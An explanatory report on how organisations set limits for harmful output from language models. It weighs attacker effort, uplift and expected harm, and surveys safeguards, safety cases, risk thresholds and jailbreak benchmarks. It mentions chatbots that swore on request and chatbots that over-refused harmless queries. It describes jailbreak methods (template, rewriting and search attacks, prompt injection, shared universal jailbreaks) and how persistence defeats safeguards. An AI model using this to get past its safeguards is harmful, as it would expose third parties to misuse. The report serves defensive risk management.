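# Setting risk appetite for harmful output from language models: attacker effort, potential harm and the case for controls

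## What an organisation decides when it sets a limit on harmful output

A large language model is a computer program trained on vast amounts of text to write replies. Companies sell these models as customer-service chatbots, coding tools and general assistants. The training that lets a model write a cover letter also lets it write an insult, a fraud script or laboratory instructions, so companies add safeguards (or controls), which are any measures meant to stop harmful output or its use. Because safeguards sometimes fail, anyone who builds or runs a model has to decide how much harmful output to tolerate, and of what kind.

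### One word for two very different failures

In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, was trying to find a parcel. The delivery firm DPD's chatbot could neither help him nor put him through to a person. He asked it for a joke, then for a poem about how useless it was, which it wrote. The bot mentioned a ban on swearing but swore when he asked it to, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (2024). Beauchamp said the exchange took ten minutes. DPD blamed a system update and switched off the AI part of the service.

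Suppose someone asks a general assistant for help growing a dangerous virus. The assistant refuses, but the person keeps rewording the request until it provides the instructions.

Both people used a jailbreak, or bypass, which is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The term applies whether the output is a rude poem or a weapon. *Jailbreaking risk for AI*, an entry in IBM's catalogue of AI risks, is just as broad, and it lists the possible consequences for a business as fines, reputational harm and other legal consequences. That list fits the DPD case but fits the virus badly, because the main worry about a weaponised virus is the harm it could do to people.

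The kind of bypass that worries specialists most is a universal jailbreak, a reusable one that works on most harmful requests in a whole domain, such as biology or hacking. Xander Davies works on breaking safeguards at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) distinguishes a universal jailbreak from a one-off toxic reply and calls it "a recipe you can use to consistently get out harmful, accurate information". Reusability matters because making a weapon takes many steps and an attacker will have questions at each one, so a single lucky answer is of little use. Davies reports that testers needed about five hours to get past the safeguards on biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content.

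The acceptable failure rate depends on how much damage a failure could do. DPD's bot seemed to be back online within days of the poem, and the firm suffered some embarrassment. A parcel company could tolerate an incident like that every few months. Nobody can recall a virus once it is released, so the same failure rate could be far too high for an assistant that can explain how to make one.

### Appetite, tolerance and what remains

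Risk management already has terms for this kind of decision. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces unchanged the official vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines risk appetite as the amount and type of risk an organisation is "willing to pursue or retain", and residual risk as the risk that remains after the organisation has put its controls in place.

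Risk tolerance is defined less consistently. ISO defines it as readiness to bear the residual risk in order to meet one's objectives, which sounds much like appetite. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a more useful distinction. It treats appetite as broad direction from senior leaders and tolerance as the specific limit that managers derive from it. In this narrower sense, tolerance is the limit for one kind of risk beyond which the organisation must act.

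One of their made-up examples shows the difference between a risk appetite and a limit that people can check. The leaders of a global retailer state their appetite by declaring that disruptions to customer-facing websites must be minimal, which is too vague to check. Regional managers may then set a checkable limit, permitting outages of up to four hours for no more than 5% of customers. In another example, a university accepts the loss of up to 10% of its students' laptops, because preventing the losses would cost more than the laptops, but has no appetite for losing sensitive data. It meets both conditions by keeping sensitive data off the laptops.

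A shop with a chatbot could take the same approach as the university. It might accept swearing in one conversation in ten thousand, withdraw the chatbot if the rate went higher, and treat a single confirmed case of help with violence as grounds for switching it off the same day. (The numbers are illustrative.) The shop needs separate limits because a single figure for "harmful output" would combine swearing with much more serious harms, such as help with making a bomb.

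### Why zero is not a setting

A board can write "zero harmful output" into its policy. No dial on the model corresponds to it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing up to late 2025, records universal jailbreaks in every system the institute tested. Results from 2026 are more mixed. The research group FAR.AI attacked four leading models to find out how much a reliable jailbreak would cost. Its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that two of them, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood everything the group tried, and that it found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. This is real progress, but it sets a minimum cost for such a jailbreak and does not rule one out. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 records that the UK institute found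 universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing up to launch, some within hours. Those testers had extensive inside access that ordinary customers lack.

Single harmful answers are easier to get. For *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a team at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran automated attacks on three Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests. The team measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given attack and number of tries. Fable 5 had the lowest rate, 2.72%, on the two kinds of attack tried on all three models, but it still gave 620 confirmed harmful answers over the whole study. Its successor, Fable 5.1, had the highest rate, 8.19%, so a newer model is not necessarily safer. The Fable 5 result is compatible with FAR.AI's, because FAR.AI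 was looking for a reusable recipe, and a model can resist that while still giving individual harmful answers.

According to the notes in the ISO vocabulary, controls "do not always exert the intended" effect, and residual risk can include risks nobody has identified. Of the responses it lists, only avoiding the activity altogether removes an organisation's own exposure, and for a chatbot that means not having one. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of an AI risk framework that the agency is now revising, argues against aiming for zero risk on practical grounds, because some failures will happen whatever anyone does and an organisation that refuses to accept this puts scarce effort into the wrong ones. For example, a firm that treats every swear word as urgently as a request for help with weapons will have less attention left for the more serious request.

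NIST holds that where severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risk is present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risk. An organisation can have no appetite for a harm and still carry some residual risk of it. Having no appetite commits it to keep adding controls, or to withdraw the product, for as long as the remaining risk is more than it can justify.

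### Who loses

Harmful output can cause four kinds of loss, and they fall on different people.

Most companies think first about offence and damage to their reputation, and the DPD poem involved only these harms. Customers may feel insulted and the firm looks foolish, but the deployer bears nearly all of the loss. This makes it the easiest kind of harm to set a limit for, because the organisation that chooses the limit also suffers most if the limit is wrong.

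Harm to the user is different because the person typing is the person hurt. Someone in distress who coaxes a chatbot into giving advice on self-harm is both the attacker, in the security sense, and the victim. More than a third of people in the UK have used AI for emotional support or social interaction, according to the UK AI Security Institute, so the exposed group is large. The user and their family bear the injury, though the company may later face a lawsuit.

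Harm to third parties falls on people other than the user, such as the targets of scams, faked images or break-ins, while the user gets what they wanted. Criminal groups and attackers linked to states already use general-purpose AI in their operations, according to the summary of a 2026 international scientific review in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The victims never agreed to any terms of service and may never learn that a model was involved.

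Mass harm means injury on the scale of an epidemic or a failed power grid. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an industry body of leading AI developers, concentrates on harm on this scale from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems acting autonomously in dangerous ways. The public bears the loss, because a company can lose at most everything it owns and an epidemic would cost vastly more.

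An organisation that counts only its own losses will set its limits too loosely for the worst harms. The standard definitions of risk do not entirely prevent this. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and covers people outside the organisation through a note that objectives relate to the needs and expectations of interested parties. NIST directly counts harm to individuals, communities and society, and notes that the people harmed are not always users of the system.

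### Two organisations, two decisions

The developer trains the model, and the deployer builds it into a product or service. One company can be both, as when an AI laboratory runs its own assistant, but a parcel firm or a bank usually pays to use a model that another company trained.

Developers and deployers each know things the other does not. NIST observes that developers often have no information about how customers will use a system, and deployers may not realise that their particular use carries risks the developer never considered. A developer cannot know how much swearing a given bank will tolerate. The bank has no virologists to test whether the model can help make a pathogen, so it must rely on the developer for that. Deployers should therefore set most of the limits on offence, and developers most of the limits on mass harm. Harm to users and third parties is less clearly the responsibility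 of either, so each can too easily assume that the other has dealt with it.

Both have the same four choices, though in practice these look quite different.

| Choice | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Release the model with a known weakness and keep watching it | Run the chatbot as supplied and check its logs |
| Add a control | Train the model to refuse more, or screen its answers | Add a filter, or narrow the tasks the bot will take on |
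| Restrict access | Offer the riskiest abilities only to verified users | Limit the tool to staff or logged-in customers |
| Withhold | Keep the model in-house or shelve it | Switch off the AI part, as DPD did |

ISO describes accepting a risk as an informed decision and says that accepted risks remain subject to monitoring and review. A firm that never tested its chatbot has not accepted the risk of a jailbreak, because it doesn't know about the risk. ISO also lists sharing the risk through insurance or contracts as an option, but this shifts only the financial loss and doesn't help a person who lost their savings to a scam that used the chatbot.

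The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, has to set the limit on harmful output before release, because afterwards users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

### The main safeguards

Refusal training is the most familiar control. The developer shows the model examples of declining harmful requests and rewards the answers that people, or other AI systems, prefer. This changes the model's behaviour without removing the information it has learned. The Frontier Model Forum reports that further training on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens of them, can undo refusal training. A model given too much refusal training starts to decline ordinary medical questions.

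Data filtering removes dangerous material before training. But much of this material is dual use. Text on how pathogens work, for example, supports vaccine research as well as weapons development. Even after filtering, a model can develop a dangerous ability by combining information from harmless sources, and a user can supply the missing knowledge in the conversation.

A classifier is a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classes as harmful. Some can cut off an answer midway. A probe takes less computing power and checks the model's internal activity, rather than its text, for warning patterns. Deployers can install their own classifiers and choose how strict to make them. A stricter classifier catches more misuse but also blocks more innocent people, and it may still miss misuse made up of parts that look harmless separately.

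Monitoring means keeping records of use and searching them for patterns that instant checks miss. Human reviewers judge doubtful cases better than software, but they are slow, and users may not want strangers reading their conversations. The search usually happens after the first harmful answer has gone out, but the organisation can still end a campaign of misuse by closing accounts or, in severe cases, calling the police.

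Access limits govern who may use a model and for what. A developer can verify identities, release a model in stages, or restrict some abilities to approved customers. It can also loosen controls for some users, for instance by giving verified medical researchers a version that discusses pathogens more freely. How well these limits work depends on how well the developer checks who is behind each account.

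Because each of these safeguards lets some harmful output through, developers combine them, which is called defence-in-depth. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that layering strengthens overall protection, but also cites tests in which sophisticated attackers bypassed the safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

### What goes into the decision

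An organisation should raise or lower the limit according to four factors. The first is attacker effort, meaning the time, money, skill and number of attempts needed to get usable harmful output. The second is the harm that the output could do, which organisations commonly combine with the likelihood of that harm in a single score.

An organisation also considers whether people can get the same output elsewhere. Blocking an answer protects nobody if a search engine gives the same one. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better an attacker does with the model than with the tools already at hand. They use "marginal risk" for the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools, information and other models allow.

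The last is the downside of the controls. They use computing power and add delay, but the larger problem is often false refusals, where a model or classifier blocks a harmless request. The chatbot of Virgin Money, a British bank, reprimanded a customer for typing "virgin", which is part of the bank's own name (Hogg, *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’*, 2025). That caused some irritation and a bad headline, but an equally crude filter on an assistant for biologists would turn away people working on vaccines.

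## How effort and harm are weighed against each other

An organisation can combine attacker effort, potential harm and the help available elsewhere into one estimate of the harm its model adds in a year:

Added harm = A × b × (q1 − q0) × S

A is the number of people trying to get the harmful output, and b is the share of them who get past the safeguards. The chance that someone with the output carries out the harm is q1, and the chance that they would do so without it is q0. The uplift, written as a probability, is therefore q1 − q0. S is the size of the loss.

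The result is an expected value, meaning the average loss over many years like this one. Most safeguards lower b because they make a jailbreak slower, more expensive or riskier to find. A control is worth having when the harm it prevents outweighs its drawbacks, including the harmless requests it blocks.

### Two invented examples

Suppose 10,000 people a year try to make a shop's chatbot write something offensive, and half of them succeed. Each success costs the shop $20 in complaints and lost goodwill. The harm happens as soon as the words appear and couldn't happen without the chatbot, so q1 is 1 and q0 is 0. The yearly loss is 10,000 × 0.5 × $20, or $100,000. A filter that cuts the success rate, b, to 0.05 would reduce the loss to $10,000, saving $90,000.

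The filter costs $40,000 a year to run. It screens 5 million harmless chats, and each one it blocks costs the shop $1. At a false refusal rate of 0.2%, it blocks 10,000 of them, so the total cost is $50,000 and the shop comes out $40,000 ahead. At 2%, it blocks 100,000, the total cost is $140,000, and the shop is $50,000 worse off than if it had tolerated the swearing. The filter breaks even at 1%. The shop can find out whether its rate is above or below 1% by running the filter over a sample of last month's conversations.

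Suppose 50 people a year ask a general assistant for help with a weapon that could do $10 billion of damage. Half get past the safeguards, and a better control would cut that to 2%. Having the answer adds 0.0001 to a person's chance of carrying out the attack.

| Invented figures, per year | Offensive chatbot | Weapon help |
|---|---|---|
| People trying (A) | 10,000 | 50 |
| Share who get past (b), without and with the control | 0.5 and 0.05 | 0.5 and 0.02 |
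| Added chance of harm (q1 − q0) | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Loss per success (S) | $20 | $10 billion |
| Added harm, without and with the control | $100,000 and $10,000 | $25 million and $1 million |
| Harm removed | $90,000 | $24 million |

On these figures, fifty people asking about a weapon justify spending more than 250 times as much as ten thousand people asking for rude words. But the $24 million depends on the value of q1 − q0, which nobody has observed. The control saves $240,000 if the true value is a hundred times smaller, and $2.4 billion if it is a hundred times larger. A developer considering a control that costs $1 million a year would reject it in the first case and buy it in the second.

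The developer can still use the formula by working backwards from the control's cost to a break-even probability. At $1 million a year, the control pays for itself if an answer raises the probability of harm by more than about 1 in 240,000. People who can't agree on the exact increase may still agree on whether it is above or below that.

If q0 equals q1, the saving is zero, no matter how many people get past the safeguards. The two can be equal because the answer is useless or because the person could have found the same help elsewhere.

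### Estimates for real threats

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, worked through a real version of this calculation for one threat, an individual or tiny group engineering a virus that causes an epidemic. His model has six terms: how many people there are of a given type, what share could make the virus, what share the authorities would still stop, how many would try in a year, how often an attack would cause an epidemic, and how many people would die. He then assumed that future AI without safeguards could coach people through the laboratory work and help plan the attack.

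Under that assumption, the number of people able to engineer a virus rises from about 89,000 to 981,000. Righetti estimates that fewer than one in a million of them are likely to try in any year. Even so, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion in harm.

The 90% range for the 1.0% estimate is 0.15% to 13%. The top is nearly ninety times the bottom, so the hundredfold error in the invented example is about the right size. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting events) reviewed the work and gave a middle estimate of 0.6%. That is reassuringly close to 1.0%, but they were supplying values for the terms of Righetti's own model and may have made the same mistakes.

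*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a separate survey of 46 experts, used a broader definition of the threat. The experts' median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

Better evidence can narrow the range of such guesses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasts moved noticeably closer together after forecasters saw the results of a laboratory trial and one another's predictions. The forecasters also expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to only double if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from using a model. That seems sensible, because a person who gains laboratory skill still faces other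 obstacles.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models hacking risk with almost the same four terms: the number of attackers, the attacks each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. Modellers first estimate the risk without AI, then estimate how AI changes it. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes this method. Current AI increased the estimated risk in seven of nine scenarios. No single term drove the increase, so a developer that tracks only attackers' skill will miss the effect of a rise in their number.

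Nine security experts estimated the terms for one of those scenarios. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which have to fall between 0 and 1. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, but published them so that experts could see exactly where they disagree.

### When effort deters an attacker

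b depends on how much effort people are prepared to make as well as on the safeguards, although the formula makes it look fixed. Someone who wants a screenshot of a rude answer may stop after ten minutes, while a criminal will compare the effort a jailbreak takes with what the answer could earn. If people hear that a model isn't worth attacking, A falls as well.

Research on ordinary cybercrime supports this. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft technical report, tries to explain why most internet users come to no harm each year even though so many have weak security. It argues that anyone who attacks on a large scale has to make a profit on average. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but discovering a million dogs' names would cost far more than they are worth.

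Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, tested a related idea on a dataset covering two million attack signatures, the traces that security software records. Writing a new attack takes a lot of effort upfront, so they predicted that mass attackers would keep using an old one until it stopped working and would prefer flaws that were easy to exploit. The data supported these predictions. They also cite earlier work in which real-world attacks concentrated on about 100 of some 50,000 known flaws.

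These findings come from before language models could write attack code, and AI may have reduced the upfront effort that explains them. They also describe people who attack for gain in large numbers. A person who wants to kill strangers isn't seeking profit, and a government can pay staff to keep trying. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that sophisticated and persistent actors continuously test the company's safeguards. Effort therefore deters best where the stakes are low or moderate, and worst among the attackers behind the largest values of S.

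Attackers who need more attempts are also more likely to be caught. Suppose, again using invented figures, that each failed attempt carries a 2% chance of getting the user banned. Someone who needs five attempts has a 90% chance of finishing before being banned, compared with 13% for someone who needs a hundred. A safeguard that only slows attackers down can therefore stop many of them, provided that someone monitors the logs and banned users can't easily open new accounts.

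Attackers can also switch to another model. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes groups that planned their operations with ChatGPT and then used other models to carry them out. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also reports attackers using different models at different stages of an operation.

A refusal may not even cause much delay. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* describes how a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. The model refused, but the user later came back for help polishing a status report on what appeared to be the same campaign, already under way. The safeguard worked in the sense that b was zero, but it doesn't seem to have protected Takaichi. In the formula, q0 covers what the user could do with other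 tools, and it was evidently high here.

### One jailbreak, many users

A universal jailbreak undermines deterrence because only one person has to find it. Fifty people who each need 40 hours to find their own jailbreak spend 2,000 hours in total, but if the first one posts a universal method online, the other forty-nine need only a few minutes each. Allodi and colleagues note that mass attackers seldom build their own tools and usually take them from a shared pool, including underground markets that rent them out.

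A test of how long a typical attacker needs can therefore be badly misleading. The risk depends on how long the fastest attacker needs, whether that person shares the method and how soon the developer blocks it. In the weapon example, a shared jailbreak that raises b from 0.02 back to 0.5 erases the control's benefit at $2 million a month. Fixing the hole within a day preserves nearly all of the $24 million benefit, while taking six months loses half of it.

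### Turning testers' hours into an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could use attacker effort to estimate harm numerically. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated limit. The developer in the example is hypothetical, so the paper reports no findings about a real model.

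The developer asks specialists to write a set of harmful requests that represents the steps of a real attack. It then pays a red team, people hired to find a system's weaknesses by attacking it, to get those requests answered. For each tester, it plots the hours spent against the number of requests fulfilled, grading each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards). Testers keep their accounts in the main test, but whenever a tester would have been banned, the developer adds to that tester's hours the time a second team needs to get around the identity checks and open a new account.

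Specialists then estimate four things that a red team cannot supply: how many attempts novices make in a year (a), the damage from a successful attempt (D), how long novices are willing to keep going, and how their chance of success grows with the time they put in. Risk is a × D × the average chance of success across novices with different amounts of patience. The developer calculates this risk for a world without the assistant and for one with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the risk the assistant adds.

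The calculation treats the red team's hours as an addition to the time needed. Someone who makes Q requests a day to an assistant without safeguards needs r/Q days to make r requests. With safeguards, getting the same answers takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent on evasion. The chance of success is the same at the end of either period, because the person has the same answers.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 days with the unguarded assistant gives a novice a 5% chance of success, and that getting the same answers past the safeguards takes another 90 days. The novice then needs 150 days for the same 5% chance. If only one novice in ten would persist that long, the safeguards remove much of the risk, even though it is still possible to get every answer.

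The developer in the example keeps testing after release and promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, risk took three months to exceed the limit, because novices still needed a long time to do the rest of the work.

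That result depends on some generous assumptions. The simulation keeps the number of attempts constant after the jailbreak appears, although news of a working method could well attract more people. It also covers only novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Harm that takes only days would leave no time for a repair. They also accept that their argument is hard to make where a few answers can do serious damage.

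They call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters but think it is generally better than having none. That seems right, mainly because it shows what tests need to report. The calculation can use a record of hours spent and answers obtained, but not a bare statement that "the red team broke it". It can also use costs in dollars, such as those in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). A novice with nearly $30,000 could afford FAR.AI's lower bound of about $14,000 for the two strongest models.

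### Cheap, common harms and costly, unlikely ones

Developers also have to decide which requests a model should refuse most firmly. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expected Harm* that the usual tests treat every answered harmful request as equally dangerous and ignore how hard the answer would be to act on. They define expected harm as the severity of the harm multiplied by the probability that the user carries it out, given the model's response.

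They had no data on that probability, so they used execution cost as a stand-in. It covers the expertise, equipment and time that an act needs, and whether the act is legal. The scale runs from 1, for trivial acts such as writing a threatening message, to 5, for acts that need rare expertise and extensive resources, such as developing a biological weapon. A higher score means a lower likelihood. An AI model, gpt-oss-120b, assigned the scores. On 115 requests that people had also scored, its score matched theirs exactly 68% of the time and was within one point 96% of the time.

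Chen and colleagues found that models refuse high-cost, unlikely threats more firmly than low-cost, common ones. On one set of harmful requests, an open-weight OpenAI model answered 6.9% of those with a severity of 3 and the lowest cost, but none of those with the same severity and the highest cost. Real users' harmful requests are mostly about low-cost acts. Their average costs were 1.35 and 1.13 in two large collections of real conversations, while requests in four standard safety tests averaged about one and a half times as much. A model can therefore do well on the tests and still fail to refuse the harmful requests people make most often.

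It doesn't follow that developers have their priorities backwards. Expected harm as Chen and colleagues define it has no q0. Someone who wants to send a threatening message can write one unaided, so refusing to help may prevent very little, however likely the threat is. For an act that needs rare expertise, the model's answer could be the part the person is missing. (It could also be useless to someone with no laboratory.)

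The five-point severity scale also understates differences in harm. It makes the worst act five times as bad as the mildest, but the losses in the two invented examples differ by a factor of 500 million. The scores for severity and execution cost also overlap, because the AI model is instructed to consider an act's feasibility and the expertise it needs when rating severity, and execution cost largely measures the same things.

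The finding is most useful as a warning about harms with a very large A, such as scams and harassment. For these harms, a small gain for each attacker can add up to a lot of damage, and a test built around weapons won't detect it.

Severity and attacker effort leave out what legitimate users lose when a model refuses. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) accounts for this loss by rating each kind of request on five properties. Two concern harm (how much the answer would contribute to an attack, and how risky that attack is), and two concern benefit (how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users are likely to ask). The fifth is technical complexity, which affects both harm and benefit. It may be right to answer a request that thousands of security staff make every day, even if an attacker occasionally makes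 it too.

### Where expected value breaks down

Expected value suits the shop because it suffers the same small loss thousands of times a year, so the average is close to what it actually loses. In the weapon example, without the better control, the model adds 50 × 0.5 × 0.0001 attacks a year, or one every 400 years on average. The expected loss is $25 million a year, but the actual loss is nothing in almost every year and $10 billion in a year with an attack. A developer that removed the control would probably see no attack for decades and might conclude that the control had been a waste of money.

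The formula also gives a certain loss of $10,000 the same weight as a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 billion. Many people would reject that, since a society can absorb a $10,000 loss but might struggle to recover from a $10 billion one. Safety regulators often reject it too. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) found that regulators in industries such as aviation and nuclear power often set one limit for the risk of a single death and another for accidents that kill many people.

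A more practical difficulty is that the probabilities are unknown. When reasonable estimates of a risk run from 0.15% to 13%, a company that wants to release its model can choose a figure near the bottom and defend it in good faith. The calculation will then look rigorous, even though the choice of figure produced the result the company wanted.

The formula also doesn't account for who bears the loss. Suppose a control would prevent $900,000 of injuries to strangers but block a million harmless chats worth $1 each. On expected value alone, the developer should leave the control out. Strangers would then be hurt to spare users a minor annoyance, even though the users, unlike the strangers, benefit from the model.

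Koessler and colleagues note that some approaches to risk require the consent of the people affected. Nobody can get the consent of everyone who might catch an engineered virus, so a developer that took this requirement literally could never release a model that carried any such risk. Regulators use partial substitutes, such as public consultation and stricter limits for vulnerable people. Oil and gas facilities in the United States, for example, must meet tighter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

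### The case for a fixed threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance how much risk would be too much. Such a risk threshold might state that a model must not raise the likelihood of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. UK nuclear regulation similarly treats a yearly risk of killing a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

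The main reason to set a risk threshold early is that once a company has paid to train a model, it has a strong incentive to find the risk acceptable. A threshold also obliges the company to act on its risk estimates. Thresholds for different dangers can use the same unit, such as expected deaths, which makes it possible to see when a company is strict about biological risks and lax about hacking for no good reason.

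Yet a threshold depends on the same uncertain estimates as the formula. If the limit is 1% a year and the estimates range from 0.15% to 13%, nobody can tell whether the model exceeds it. Koessler and colleagues concede this, and add that a company that can no longer argue about the limit may be tempted to produce a low estimate instead. They suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps of an attack and having regulators check the results.

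Other industries have no agreed risk limit to copy either. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report limits on yearly probability that range from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

Their answer, for now, is to use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model can do before it needs stronger safeguards. Testers can much more reliably check whether a model can guide a novice through a laboratory procedure than estimate the yearly chance of an epidemic. Murray and colleagues object that a company relying on capability thresholds never measures the risk itself, so it can't tell how much its safeguards reduce that risk or whether they are sufficient. A company can use a capability threshold to decide when to act, but it needs something like the calculation by Clymer and colleagues to know whether it has done enough.

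Defenders of expected value also reply that a single fixed line ignores how much must be spent or given up to reduce risk. A company whose model falls just below the line has no duty to make a cheap repair that would halve the remaining risk, while a company whose model falls just above it has to withhold the model even if it might do enormous good. Many industries use two lines instead. Risk above the upper line is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the lines, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. A control that costs somewhat more than the harm it removes may therefore still be compulsory, although a plain expected-value calculation would reject it. Critics call the rule for the middle range vague, and some say it makes companies too cautious.

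The plain formula is enough for the shop, which can correct its figures every month. A developer whose model might help with a weapon should set an upper limit before it sees the test results. Below that limit, it can use the formula to choose between controls, while deliberately favouring the protection of people who never agreed to the risk.

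## Tests of how much effort a jailbreak takes

Most published tests report a success rate, which is not enough for the calculation by Clymer and colleagues. Some report computing power, money or hours of expert work, and the same model can seem much harder to jailbreak on one of these measures than on another.

### Success rates and repeated tries

A jailbreak's success rate is hard to interpret without a baseline, because some models answer undisguised harmful requests. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) therefore compares a model's answers to the original requests with its answers to versions reworked by an attack technique. If a model answers 20% of the original requests and 25% of the reworked ones (invented figures), the technique has raised the success rate by only five percentage points.

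The number of tries matters even more. Suppose an attack works 5% of the time, tries are free, and each try is independent of the others. The chance that n tries all fail is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

If each try has a 5% chance of success and takes half a minute, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within an hour. Cutting the success rate to 1% only raises the number of tries needed for an even chance of success from 14 to 69.

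Real tries are rarely independent. If a model answered 5% of requests every time and refused the other 95% every time, a hundred tries would be no better than one. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports results between that extreme and full independence. It studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. An attacking model succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.9% of cases on the first try and 7.3% within ten, whereas ten independent tries would have succeeded in about 25%. Testers who want to know how much persistence helps need to measure success at several numbers of tries, because the formula for independent tries can be very inaccurate.

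The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports the chance that a jailbreak works on a single attempt. For help with biological weapons, this is 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, the figures are 1.4%, 2.3% and 5.7%. If attackers could keep trying without penalty and each attempt were independent, they would need about 24 attempts for an even chance of getting biological help from Astra and 11 for Neon, a difference of a few minutes. The gap would matter much more if the developers banned people after a few failures.

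Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people attack models for prizes without knowing which model they are attacking. In the contest of 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which broke a model's safeguards. The rate was 0.3% for the model that was hardest to break and 11.4% for the easiest.

Results also varied widely between entrants. Only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, achieved at least one break, although the average entrant sent more than 1,200 messages. Those who succeeded averaged 133 breaks each. The average rate is of some use to an organisation worried about casual users, but one worried about skilled attackers needs to know how the best entrants did.

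### Computing cost

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, object that success rates treat all attacks as if they took equal effort. In their example, two models are asked for a defamatory article. One complies at once, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. Attacks on both models have a success rate of 100% within ten tries, although the second model takes ten times the effort.

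Another way to measure the effort a jailbreak takes is to count the basic arithmetic operations the attack uses. The idea comes from computer security, where engineers rate a system by the computing work needed to break into it. Running a model once takes roughly 2 × N × L operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and L is the length of the text in tokens (words or parts of words). The total includes the operations used by the target model, any AI system that helps the attacker, and the AI system that judges whether the attack succeeded.

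Ehghaghi and colleagues plot a risk-compute curve. For each number of tries up to ten, it shows the average computing work per request and the share of requests the model has answered by then. The computing work at which that share reaches 50% is a single figure for comparing models or attacks.

They drew these curves for ten small open-weight models under three kinds of attack. Template attacks wrap the request in ready-made text, rewriting attacks use a second AI model to revise the request after each failure, and search attacks use the target's internal workings to look for text that weakens its refusals. These are the results for the final version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters:

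| Attack on Tulu 3 | Work to reach 50% (trillion operations) | Success within ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 25.7 | 90% |
| Rewriting | 72.4 | 79% |
| Search | 503.6 | 54% |

The attack that took the least effort was also the most successful. A developer that tested only the search attack would have overestimated the effort an attacker needs by a factor of about 20.

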